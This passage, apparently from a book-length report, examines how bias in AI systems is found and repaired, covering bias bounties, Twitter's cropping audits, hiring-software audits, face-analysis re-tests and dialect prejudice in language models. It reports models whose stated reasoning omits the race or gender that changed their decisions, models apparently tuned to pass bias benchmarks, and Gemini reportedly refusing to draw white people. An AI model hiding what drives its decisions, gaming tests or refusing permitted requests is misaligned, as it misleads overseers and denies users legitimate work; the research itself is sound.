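Groups overlap, so a change that helps one group can hurt another that an earlier change helped. Suppose the operator accepts a model that lowers the error rate for people over 60 to 10%. Later it accepts a model that lowers the error rate for women from 20% to 15% overall but makes more mistakes on older women. The error rate for people over 60 goes back up to 16%.

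After every accepted change, the algorithm compares the new system with all its earlier versions on each group that a finder has identified. In this case, the version from before the women's model did better on people over 60. Using that version for them would gain 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 points, which is above the one-point minimum, so the algorithm adds a rule at the front of the system that sends everyone over 60 to the old version. The women's model now applies only to younger women. The error for women as a whole falls further, to 12.6%, because older women no longer get the worse predictions.

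The algorithm repeats the comparison until no earlier version offers a large enough gain. This process must end because each repair also lowers the total error, so repairs count toward the same limit as other changes.

The protection is weaker for small groups. It guarantees that a group's error stays within ε/μ of its lowest past level, where ε is the minimum gain and μ is the group's share of users. With a minimum gain of one point, the guarantee allows error to rise by up to 10 points for a group that makes up 10% of users and 50 points for one that makes up 2%. Small groups also have more difficulty getting new findings accepted. A group with 0.4% of users has practically no chance, because even a model that cut the group's error from 100% to zero would gain only 0.4 points overall, and the algorithm rejects any measured gain below 0.75.

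The operator could lower the minimum, but then it needs a larger holdout set. Finders learn something each time the operator accepts or rejects a submission, and with enough attempts they could tailor one to the quirks of the holdout set. To keep its guarantees despite this, the algorithm needs

n ≥ 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

cases, where U is the number of submissions and δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantees fail. The formula is generous about submissions: going from a thousand to a million raises n by only about two-thirds. It is harsh about ε, since halving the minimum gain multiplies n by eight. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% risk and a minimum of one point, n is about 690 million. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention more advanced methods that would cut this about tenfold. These are worst-case figures, and a much smaller set will probably do in practice, but without the proof.

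### Two classroom trials

In 2022, 36 teams of students at the University of Pennsylvania tried a simplified version on census data. One of the most successful teams cut the error from 27.96% to 16.68% with 15 changes. The first two changes were a new model for men and then one for women, which together replaced the original model for everybody and accounted for 10.98 of the 11.28 points. The other 13 covered groups such as estate agents and office clerks, and none reduced the error by as much as a tenth of a point. With a minimum improvement of one point, the system would have accepted only the first two changes.

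*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that followed in 2023. Teams of students submitted 6,914 changes to a shared model that predicted people's incomes. The system accepted 20, from 11 of the 45 teams. Nearly half of the submissions came from one team that had automated the process, and their volume delayed the other teams' submissions. The final shared model beat the best single team's model, but only by about 0.01%.

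Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped. The checks accepted 25.8% of the groups students picked by hand and 13.6% of those an algorithm picked. These figures include acceptances to each team's own model as well as the shared one. This modestly supports asking people to look for bias, though the students had taken a course on fairness and nobody compared them with members of the affected groups.

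### What the algorithm can't repair

The algorithm needs answers that the operator can trust. In the US health care case, the holdout set would have contained patients' costs, so an automatic bounty would have rejected a finder's better model of Black patients' needs and left the bias in place. The method also can't help people who are missing from the data, although a group whose error stays high despite many attempts is a sign that the operator should collect more data.

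The system must also identify who is in the group each time it makes a prediction. This is easy when a census record lists age and sex, but harder with photos. A chatbot that guesses someone's ethnicity from a name may repeat the mistake that Amina reported.

Even when the system can identify a person's group, the law may forbid using different models for different groups. US employers, for example, may not adjust job test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. An operator bound by such a law can still treat an accepted submission as proof that better predictions are possible, and then try to improve the single model it uses for everyone.

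Many biases aren't prediction errors. A story in which every nurse is a woman has no correct version to compare it with, and counting a slur as one more mistake understates its harm. The algorithm also lowers each group's error as far as finders can get it, without equalising error across groups, so one group may still have twice the error of another.

For the same reason, the algorithm doesn't apply to Amina's case, since a demand for proof of income isn't a wrong prediction. For most chatbots, the operator will have to write the tests and look for the cause by hand, as the letting agency did.

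### Training to the test

Developers can see from a collection of old failures exactly what the next version will have to do. They can add instructions or training examples until every test passes, but the system may be no fairer to anyone whose enquiry differs slightly from the ones tested.

Some evidence suggests that this happens with public benchmarks. *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025) added small amounts of context to standard bias questions and found that models which had seemed fair then relied on stereotypes. The effect was greatest for less-studied traits, such as age, disability and socio-economic status. The paper suggests that models may have adapted to the benchmark's format. Its results can't show whether the models did worse because developers had trained them on the original questions or because the added context made the questions harder.

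The sibling search offers a defence. The letting agency could show its engineers half of the 1,000 messages and keep the other half for a colleague who isn't working on the repair. If the gap between names falls to one point on the visible half but stays at eight on the hidden half, the repair works only on the messages the engineers saw. The colleague should report only whether the version passed, as the bounty algorithm does, and occasionally write new siblings, because each result reveals a little about the hidden messages.

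A more stubborn problem is that the collection grows where people complain. After five years the agency might have 40 tests about names and none about wheelchair users, who may have given up on the chatbot without telling anyone. Those 40 tests would not measure how a new version treats wheelchair users. The operator can count its tests by group and situation, commission an audit where there are few, and add any failures from the audit to the collection.

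Old tests also cost money to run. With 500 reports and 1,000 messages for each, every release would need half a million answers. The agency can merge overlapping tests and run a small sample of the rest, but it should be slow to delete a test just because the system always passes, since that is the expected result when the repair is working.

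## Which failures reports and audits each find

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will happen about 10,000 times in a billion uses. If one affected user in 500 complains, the operator receives about 20 reports. An audit of 3,000 randomly chosen cases has only a 3% chance of including this failure. It would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance.

An auditor who knows which group to test is much more likely to find a rare failure. Suppose wheelchair users appear in one photo in 1,000, and an image system mislabels one in 100 of those photos and no others, for an overall rate of one failure in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 photos has a 3% chance of including a failure. If the auditor reserves 300 of the 3,000 for photos of wheelchair users, the chance rises to 95%. But someone first has to suspect that wheelchair users are at risk, and often the only reason to suspect it is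 a user's report.

Personal experience is a poor guide to gaps in selection rates. Suppose a hiring program recommends 60% of white applicants and 50% of equally qualified Black applicants. Two friends, one white and one Black, apply for the same job and compare results. They get the same result half the time, only the white friend is recommended 30% of the time, and only the Black friend is recommended 20% of the time. So in two of every five cases where their results differ, the comparison wrongly suggests that the program favors Black applicants. An auditor with records of a few hundred applicants from each group would probably detect the gap.

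### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter's photo-cropping model is an unusually good test of both approaches, because the company's staff, its users, outside researchers and bounty hunters all examined it. Twitter, now called X, began using machine learning to crop photos for its timeline in 2018. The model had learned from recordings of eye movements to give each point in a photo a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there. Twitter placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. If two people stood too far apart to fit in the preview, the crop left one of them out.

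Twitter had tested the model for bias before release. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff combined two faces in one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. They found no racial or gender bias.

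That was too few trials to be reassuring. If a model picks the white face 54% of the time, a 200-trial test will detect the preference only about one time in five. Detecting it reliably takes about 1,200 trials, which Twitter could easily have run, since software did the choosing.

In September 2020, users began posting previews in which Twitter's image-cropping tool had picked a white face over a Black one. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) describes two of them. The preview of a Zoom call photo showed a white user but not his Black colleague. The preview of an image containing both Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell showed McConnell. Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of bias, but that it had more analysis to do.

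The viral pictures in which Twitter's cropping model favoured white faces were too few to show a general pattern, so at least one user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photos. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) notes that the model favoured Black faces in that test, but with 92 trials the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

Yee and colleagues worked at Twitter and ran a much larger test. They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and placed a person from one group beside a person from another. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which cut the margin of error to one point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as departures from an even split:

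| Comparison | Group the model favoured | Departure from 50% | Share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | Women | 8 points | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 points | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 points | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 points | 52% |

The widest gap involved both race and gender: the model chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time.

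The users were therefore right that the tool favoured white people, though the average gap was much smaller than their examples suggested. They were wrong about gender, where some had posted examples of the tool choosing men over women. On average it favoured women, and by twice as much as it favoured white people.

The viral examples were misleading partly because Twitter used only the point with the highest saliency score to crop each photo. Two people in a photo usually have nearly equal scores, so a tiny difference determined who was cropped out. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest score. The same photo also always produced the same crop, so a user who repeatedly tried the Obama and McConnell image would have seen McConnell every time. But across many pairs of men, the model chose the white man 52% of the time.

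Yee and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. When they scored each photo separately instead of placing two side by side, the model's preference for white men over Black men reversed, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank. The scores evidently depended on the whole image. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. This would also explain why the user's 92 trials, which had a white background, produced the opposite result.

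### Crops of women's bodies

Users had also complained that the tool sometimes cropped photos of women to their chests or legs. Few people tested this, and Shen and colleagues found that the complaint got relatively little attention even in September 2020, when the racial examples were spreading widely.

To check for objectifying crops, Yee and colleagues sampled 100 photos of women and 100 of men, choosing images tall enough to be likely to show the whole body. In each group, no more than three crops missed the head, and those landed on things like badges and the numbers on sports jerseys, for men as well as women. Twitter reported that it had found no evidence of objectification.

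Outside researchers then got a very different figure in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane noticed that the users' examples came from red-carpet events, where celebrities pose in front of walls covered in logos. They collected 336 full-length photos of women at such events and ran them through Twitter's model. The crop focused on the woman's body, as users had described, in 138 of the photos (41%). The share ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. Google's cropping software cut into the face in three of the photos, and Apple's in none.

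Both teams concluded that lettering drew the model's crops, and in a full-length photo the lettering is often level with the person's body. They got different rates because they chose different photos. If one tall photo in 50 comes from a red-carpet event, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, and a 41% failure rate among them would produce about one bad crop. Twitter's finding was accurate for a broad sample of celebrity photos, but it provided little evidence about the situation users had complained about.

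Prabhu and colleagues tested no photos of men, so they can't say whether the tool treated men on the red carpet any better. That matters less than it would for a hiring program. Yee and colleagues accept that a preview showing a woman's body without her head can be demeaning even if the model was only responding to a logo.

The choice of photos also affected the racial results. Prabhu and colleagues copied the format of the Obama and McConnell image, a tall strip with a face at each end and white space between. In 500 trials for each pair of groups, Twitter's model chose white women over Black women 409 times (82%) and white men over Black men 294 times (59%). Given the same images, Apple's model mostly chose the Black face.

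However, Prabhu and colleagues warn against relying on any of these figures. Changing the proportions, the lighting or the background could transform the results, so a company could easily produce whichever answer it wanted. An audit of such a model needs photos like those people post and should report results separately for different kinds of photo.

### What the bounty found

In May 2021 Twitter stopped cropping standard-sized photos in its phone apps and began showing users a true preview before they posted. Yee and colleagues had also considered keeping the model but choosing the focal point at random, with better odds for higher-scoring points, or letting users pick from several suggestions.

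They argued that even equal selection rates wouldn't have been enough. Suppose a photo shows a Black man and a white man, and the preview includes only the Black man. What this implies depends on whether the post is about software engineers or criminals. Selection rates don't reflect that difference, nor do they address the complaint that users had no say in how the tool presented them.

That summer, Twitter (2021) invited outsiders to look for further harms in the cropping model, accepting entries from July 30 to August 6. Twitter later described the prizewinning entries, several of which identified biases that had nothing to do with race or gender:

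- The winner altered faces to see what raised their scores. Slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces did better. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* names the winner as Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student.
- The second-placed entry showed that in group photos the model rarely chose people with white hair. It also examined group photos that included people with disabilities, and Engadget reports that the model tended to crop them out.
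- The third-placed entry found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes.
- Another entry found a preference for emojis with lighter skin.

Both of Twitter's own tests had compared only races and genders, so neither could have found a bias against white hair or Arabic script. In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő tested the model on photos of cheap and expensive belongings and homes. The model favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms, which few people would have predicted.

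Kayser-Bril reports that Kendra Clarke of Twitter's ethics team said the company would have taken a year to find all these biases. Unlike ordinary users, the entrants could run the model themselves as often as they liked and had a reason to look for problems. They also chose their own questions, which staff auditors don't. But Twitter's judges gave points for the kind of harm and the quality of the argument as well as the evidence, so the ranking doesn't show which biases were largest or most common.

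### Four million job applications

A rejected job applicant has no evidence of bias to post that is comparable to a cropped photo. The hiring software company pymetrics screened applicants by how they played a set of online games, which measured traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the employer's existing staff from other players, then recommended applicants who played like the staff. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the software didn't recommend.

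The company pymetrics said it used the four-fifths rule to test every model for bias before release and never released one that failed. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked this claim in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, with access to the company's source code and documents, and concluded that pymetrics did what it said. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) quotes their verdict that the company "passed the audit", subject to limitations they stated.

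The audit covered only the tests that pymetrics ran before releasing a model. Those tests used more than 10,000 past players, with equal shares from each protected group. These players may have differed a lot from the people who later applied for a particular job. The company said it kept testing models on real applicants after release, but the auditors didn't examine that work. They inspected seven models. The company paid for the study and employed four of the paper's eight authors, although according to the paper those four didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

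Researchers at pymetrics had also compared selection rates among real applicants and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. But they had combined applications for different jobs at different employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records and examined each position separately. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask Bommasani's team to remove confidential information but could not veto the team's findings.

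The pooled rates again looked acceptable. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then tested every position for which at least 30 applicants in a group had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
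| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column shows the results after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which removed 40 of the 46 apparent cases for Hispanic applicants. Most of the cases for Black applicants remained.

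The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was higher, at 29,320, because far more of them had applied.

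Looking at women as a single group would have missed most of the adverse impact on Black women. The study found adverse impact on women in 1.8% of positions and on Black women in 8.5%. About half of Black women had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for an analyst job and a sales job, and each job attracts 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants.

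| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Sales | 500 (50%) | 600 (60%) | 0.83 |
| Both jobs combined | 1,100 (55%) | 1,000 (50%) | 0.91 |

The combined ratio of 0.91 satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the ratio for the analyst job falls far below the threshold. The higher rate in sales does not help the Black applicants who missed out on the analyst job. Bommasani and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a vendor recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses but could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

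US guidelines define adverse impact job by job, so testing each job separately also follows them more closely. But the official guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to let auditors combine data from several employers.

In the pymetrics data, combined ratios could still miss adverse impact in individual positions when jobs were sorted into broad occupations. Across business and financial jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, even though 13.9% of those positions had adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation in which the combined ratio for any group fell below 0.8.

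Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the software accepts 70% of each group for the analyst job and 40% of each group for the sales job. If 800 white and 200 Black applicants choose the analyst job, while 200 white and 800 Black applicants choose sales, the combined acceptance rates are 64% for white applicants and 46% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.72, although the two groups have equal acceptance rates within each job. An auditor who sees a low pooled ratio should check the separate jobs before concluding that the software is biased.

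Separate tests each include fewer people, which makes gaps harder to detect. With 30 applicants in each group, a gap of 60% against 40% would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. For 974 of the 1,746 positions, there were too few Black applicants on record to run any test. The data were good enough to establish adverse impact in the 82 positions, but they do not show that the rest are free of it.

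### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues could also use the records to follow people across employers, which no single employer could do. Of the people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, it would have rejected roughly 3% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten.

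Repeated rejection by the same vendor's models is a harm that is hard to detect in any other way, though it isn't necessarily bias in the sense of unequal treatment of groups. An applicant may notice ten rejections without knowing that the same vendor screened all ten applications, and each employer sees only its own decision. The pymetrics games make repeated rejection more likely because the vendor reused a person's results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company.

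Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because those jobs were all entry-level and the researchers had to decide which fictitious applications counted as the same person. Still, it suggests that sharing a vendor contributes to the problem.

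Applying to more jobs lowers an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

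### What the pymetrics records leave open

About 60% of the applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the number of people and positions affected. They are probably right, because the missing data excluded many positions from testing. The missing data could also distort the ratios in either direction if applicants who state their race perform differently in the games from those who don't.

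The study also doesn't identify what caused the gaps. The games include no questions about race, but how people play may still vary with it, and employers influenced each model by choosing which staff to train it on. The researchers couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models. They also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employer as well.

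Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The records end with the software's recommendation, so they don't show whom employers hired. Pymetrics used games to assess applicants, so the results may not apply to software that reads résumés.

Even with these caveats, the study is strong evidence that the earlier checks were too coarse. The outside auditors examined how pymetrics tested its models, and the company's own researchers examined the average result. Neither group had published what happened to applicants for each job.

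### Matching the method to the failure

Reports work best for failures that someone could recognise from a single output but that nobody has thought to test for. Audits work best for failures that no single output would reveal, provided someone has already thought to test for them. An operator can use this distinction to decide where to spend its next month of work. Some failures, such as the health algorithm's use of cost to stand for medical need, can't be recognised from a single output and haven't occurred to anyone as something to test. To find these, the operator needs someone with broad access to its data and the freedom to question its assumptions.

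| Type of failure | Example | Approach most likely to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare but obvious | An insulting photo label once in 100,000 uses | User reports |
| Common in one unusual situation | Crops of women's bodies in red-carpet photos | User reports, followed by an audit of that situation |
| Small average preference | A model that picks white faces 54% of the time | An audit with thousands of trials |
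| Gap in selection rates for one job | 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants recommended | An audit of each position's records |
| Bias against a group that no test covers | Cropping out people with white hair | A bounty, or broader test data |
| Stereotype that outsiders don't recognise | An insult specific to one language or region | A benchmark written with the people affected |
| Wrong prediction target | Medical cost used as a measure of need | An audit that compares predictions with real outcomes |
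| Repeated rejection across employers | The same applicant turned down for ten jobs | An audit of the vendor's linked records |
| Harm to a small group that rarely complains | Four rejected applicants from one minority | Targeted recruitment and interviews, since reports and statistics may both miss it |
| Return of a known failure | An old bias that reappears after a model update | A regression test |

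## Whether a repair reaches beyond the reported failure

After an operator repairs a biased system, critics usually check whether the failure they reported is gone, but less often check who else the repair helped. A company that stops its software from mistaking one dark-skinned woman for a man may have fixed the error for all dark-skinned women, or only for those in the photos its critics used. The software may still misjudge the same women's ages, and the repair may have made it less accurate for other people.

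Researchers tested Microsoft's commercial face analysis product three times between 2017 and 2019, along with several competitors' products, which provides an unusual chance to see how far a repair reached.

### Gender Shades and the re-test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of legislators' portraits, for the test. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

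The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* hadn't covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap in error rates between each product's worst and best groups, in percentage points.

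| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of these women. Each named company's overall error rate also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

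IBM had the most left to fix, with an error rate of about 17% for darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.46% in its own version of the test, but counted only the predictions in which its software was more than 99% confident. A customer who used every prediction would have seen an error rate closer to 17%.

Amazon and Kairos aren't a reliable control group, because nobody had run this test on them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the re-test doesn't prove that the audit caused the repairs. The timing makes it likely, though, and Microsoft wrote after the audit that it had changed its training data and its testing.

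A product tuned to the benchmark's photos, which are official portraits of politicians, might do no better on photos of other people. The researchers hadn't given the companies the benchmark, but the *Gender Shades* paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it.

### From gender to age

CelebSET, the celebrity photo test that Raji and colleagues built, helps to settle that doubt. It contains 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of darker or lighter skin and male or female gender, with 20 photos of each person. In October 2019 the researchers ran it on products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier public audit had tested. (IBM had removed face recognition from its public service the month before.) These are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups, again in percentage points:

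| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimate age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detect a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Find the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's product misclassified gender in one of 1,600 celebrity photos and Amazon's in four, so their accuracy extended beyond portraits of legislators. Celebrities may be an easy test, since their photos are all over the web and could well have been in the training data, but Clarifai still had a 19-point gap on the same photos.

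Microsoft's product, however, estimated age correctly far more often for lighter-skinned women than for darker-skinned women, and Amazon's did so far more often for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within eight years. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks the audits cover.

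Training data may explain why a gender repair wouldn't carry over to age estimation. To train an age model, a company needs photos of people whose ages it knows. Thousands of new photos labelled only "male" or "female" would do little for a separate age model.

But the figure of 29 points is less reliable than it looks. Each group had only 20 people, so each person accounts for 5% of the group's score, and a product that consistently misjudges six women by nine years loses 30 points. The lighter-skinned women were also younger, averaging 32, while the darker-skinned women averaged 37. That could explain part of Microsoft's gap but could hardly explain Amazon's, because the lighter-skinned men averaged 39. The researchers also worked out each person's age from the upload date, which would give the wrong age for a photo posted years after it was taken.

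Age is also harder to estimate than gender. Microsoft's product was right about age 74% of the time and Amazon's 58%, which leaves far more room for a gap. Nobody had measured the age gaps before *Gender Shades*, so they may have been wider in 2017.

Results on the other tasks also don't fully fit the theory that companies repair only what outsiders test. Amazon's product had almost no gap in detecting faces, although its bad publicity had been about a different task. In smile detection, all three companies' products did worst on lighter-skinned men. CelebSET is therefore fairly good evidence that accuracy on gender extended to new faces, but weaker evidence for the theory. Auditors who want to know how well a product estimates age still have to test that directly.

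### Bias that a repair leaves underneath

A different worry with language models is that a repair may remove the visible sign of a bias but leave the rest in place. Researchers met this problem earlier in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2016 researchers found that they could subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a "gender direction", then measure how far any other word's vector pointed along it. They repaired the vectors by setting that measurement to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse".

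Here is a toy version with two numbers per word, the first of which is the gender lean:

| Word | Before the repair | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| Captain | (0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

No word leans toward "he" or "she" any more, but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that word vectors can still carry gender bias after a repair. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and had software sort them into two clusters using only the repaired vectors. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the repair and about 50% expected from guessing. For vectors repaired by another method, the match was 85.6%.

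Gonen and Goldberg argued that a résumé-screening program doesn't need the word "she" to disadvantage women if it can learn from other words that tend to appear together on women's résumés.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in language models. They asked 12 models to describe the writers of tweets in African American English and of versions in standard American English, without mentioning race. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but its strongest associations with writers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant".

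The most useful comparison for judging repairs is between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, its successor, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, scored the models' associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

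| What the model was describing | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African Americans, named as such | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open prejudice went away, but the dialect prejudice barely changed. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so feedback may not be why the open prejudice went away. Whatever the cause, the improvement clearly didn't spread to the dialect prejudice. The preprint also describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant wrote. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English.

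One reason for the split could be that people who rate answers recognise an insult to a named group much more easily than a slightly lower opinion of someone who writes "finna". Another possible reason is that a safeguard that depends on detecting race can't work when the model doesn't register it. A 2025 study by Sun and others, summarised in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026), found that a version of Llama 3 trained to avoid harm often failed to register race at an early stage of processing when the context was ambiguous.

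The models Hofmann and colleagues tested are all old now, but the pattern has also appeared in two newer models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that these models' safety training had more effect when users stated their identity than when they wrote in a dialect.

### Instructions against changes inside the model

Many operators can't retrain the model they use, so they tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how reliably such instructions work. They gave language models résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed explanation of fair hiring.

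When the test included little besides the résumé, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The largest gap across all their tests was 12 points.

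The results were also hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for an explanation before the answer removed the gap. But in a test of an older Claude model, the gap came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either. Reading that reasoning would not have revealed the bias, so an operator who wants to check a repair has to compare decisions, as in a paired test.

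The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what most people would expect. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language on Meta's careers page, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. An anti-bias instruction could be leading to overcorrection, but they didn't establish the cause.

Their alternative was to change the model's internal calculations. As a model reads text, each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed in examples with names from two groups, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference as a "race direction" or "gender direction". They then adjusted every list of activations v:

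v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u is the direction, v · u measures how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages for white and Black candidates are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 3.4 and 0.8 both move to 2, and nothing else about them changes.

This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test of the four open models, and usually below 1. More importantly, the repair worked on real résumés with company details, even though the researchers had found the directions using short, artificial examples. It also worked when the résumé signalled race through a college instead of a name. Without the repair, models favoured candidates affiliated with the historically Black universities Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory.

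The repair reduced general performance only slightly for most models. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the repair requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two races and two genders, and they left out job descriptions, which real screening would include.

This result is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's, even though both repairs neutralise a direction, because the studies measured different things. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether gender could still be recovered from the vectors, while Karvonen and Marks tested whether race and gender still changed hiring decisions. A model can retain information that no longer affects one kind of decision but might still affect another.

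Dialect prejudice also responds better to internal changes. For the tweet "But I ain't doing no dishes", five out of six open models preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared several ways of getting the models to match the writer's dialect, including instructions, further training and adding a "dialect direction" to four layers. Adding the direction worked about twice as well as the next best method. The researchers found the direction using one set of tweets and tested it on another set from the same collection. It is not yet known whether a model adjusted this way would also judge the writer more fairly in a trial or a job application.

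### Gemini's overcorrection

A repair can also apply too broadly. Image generators tend to reproduce the stereotypes in their training data. In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (2026), for example, an unmodified model asked for a picture of a CEO mostly drew white, middle-aged men. When Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in February 2024, Google had tuned it to show a range of people instead.

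Within three weeks, users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founding fathers who weren't white. Others reported that Gemini refused to draw white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

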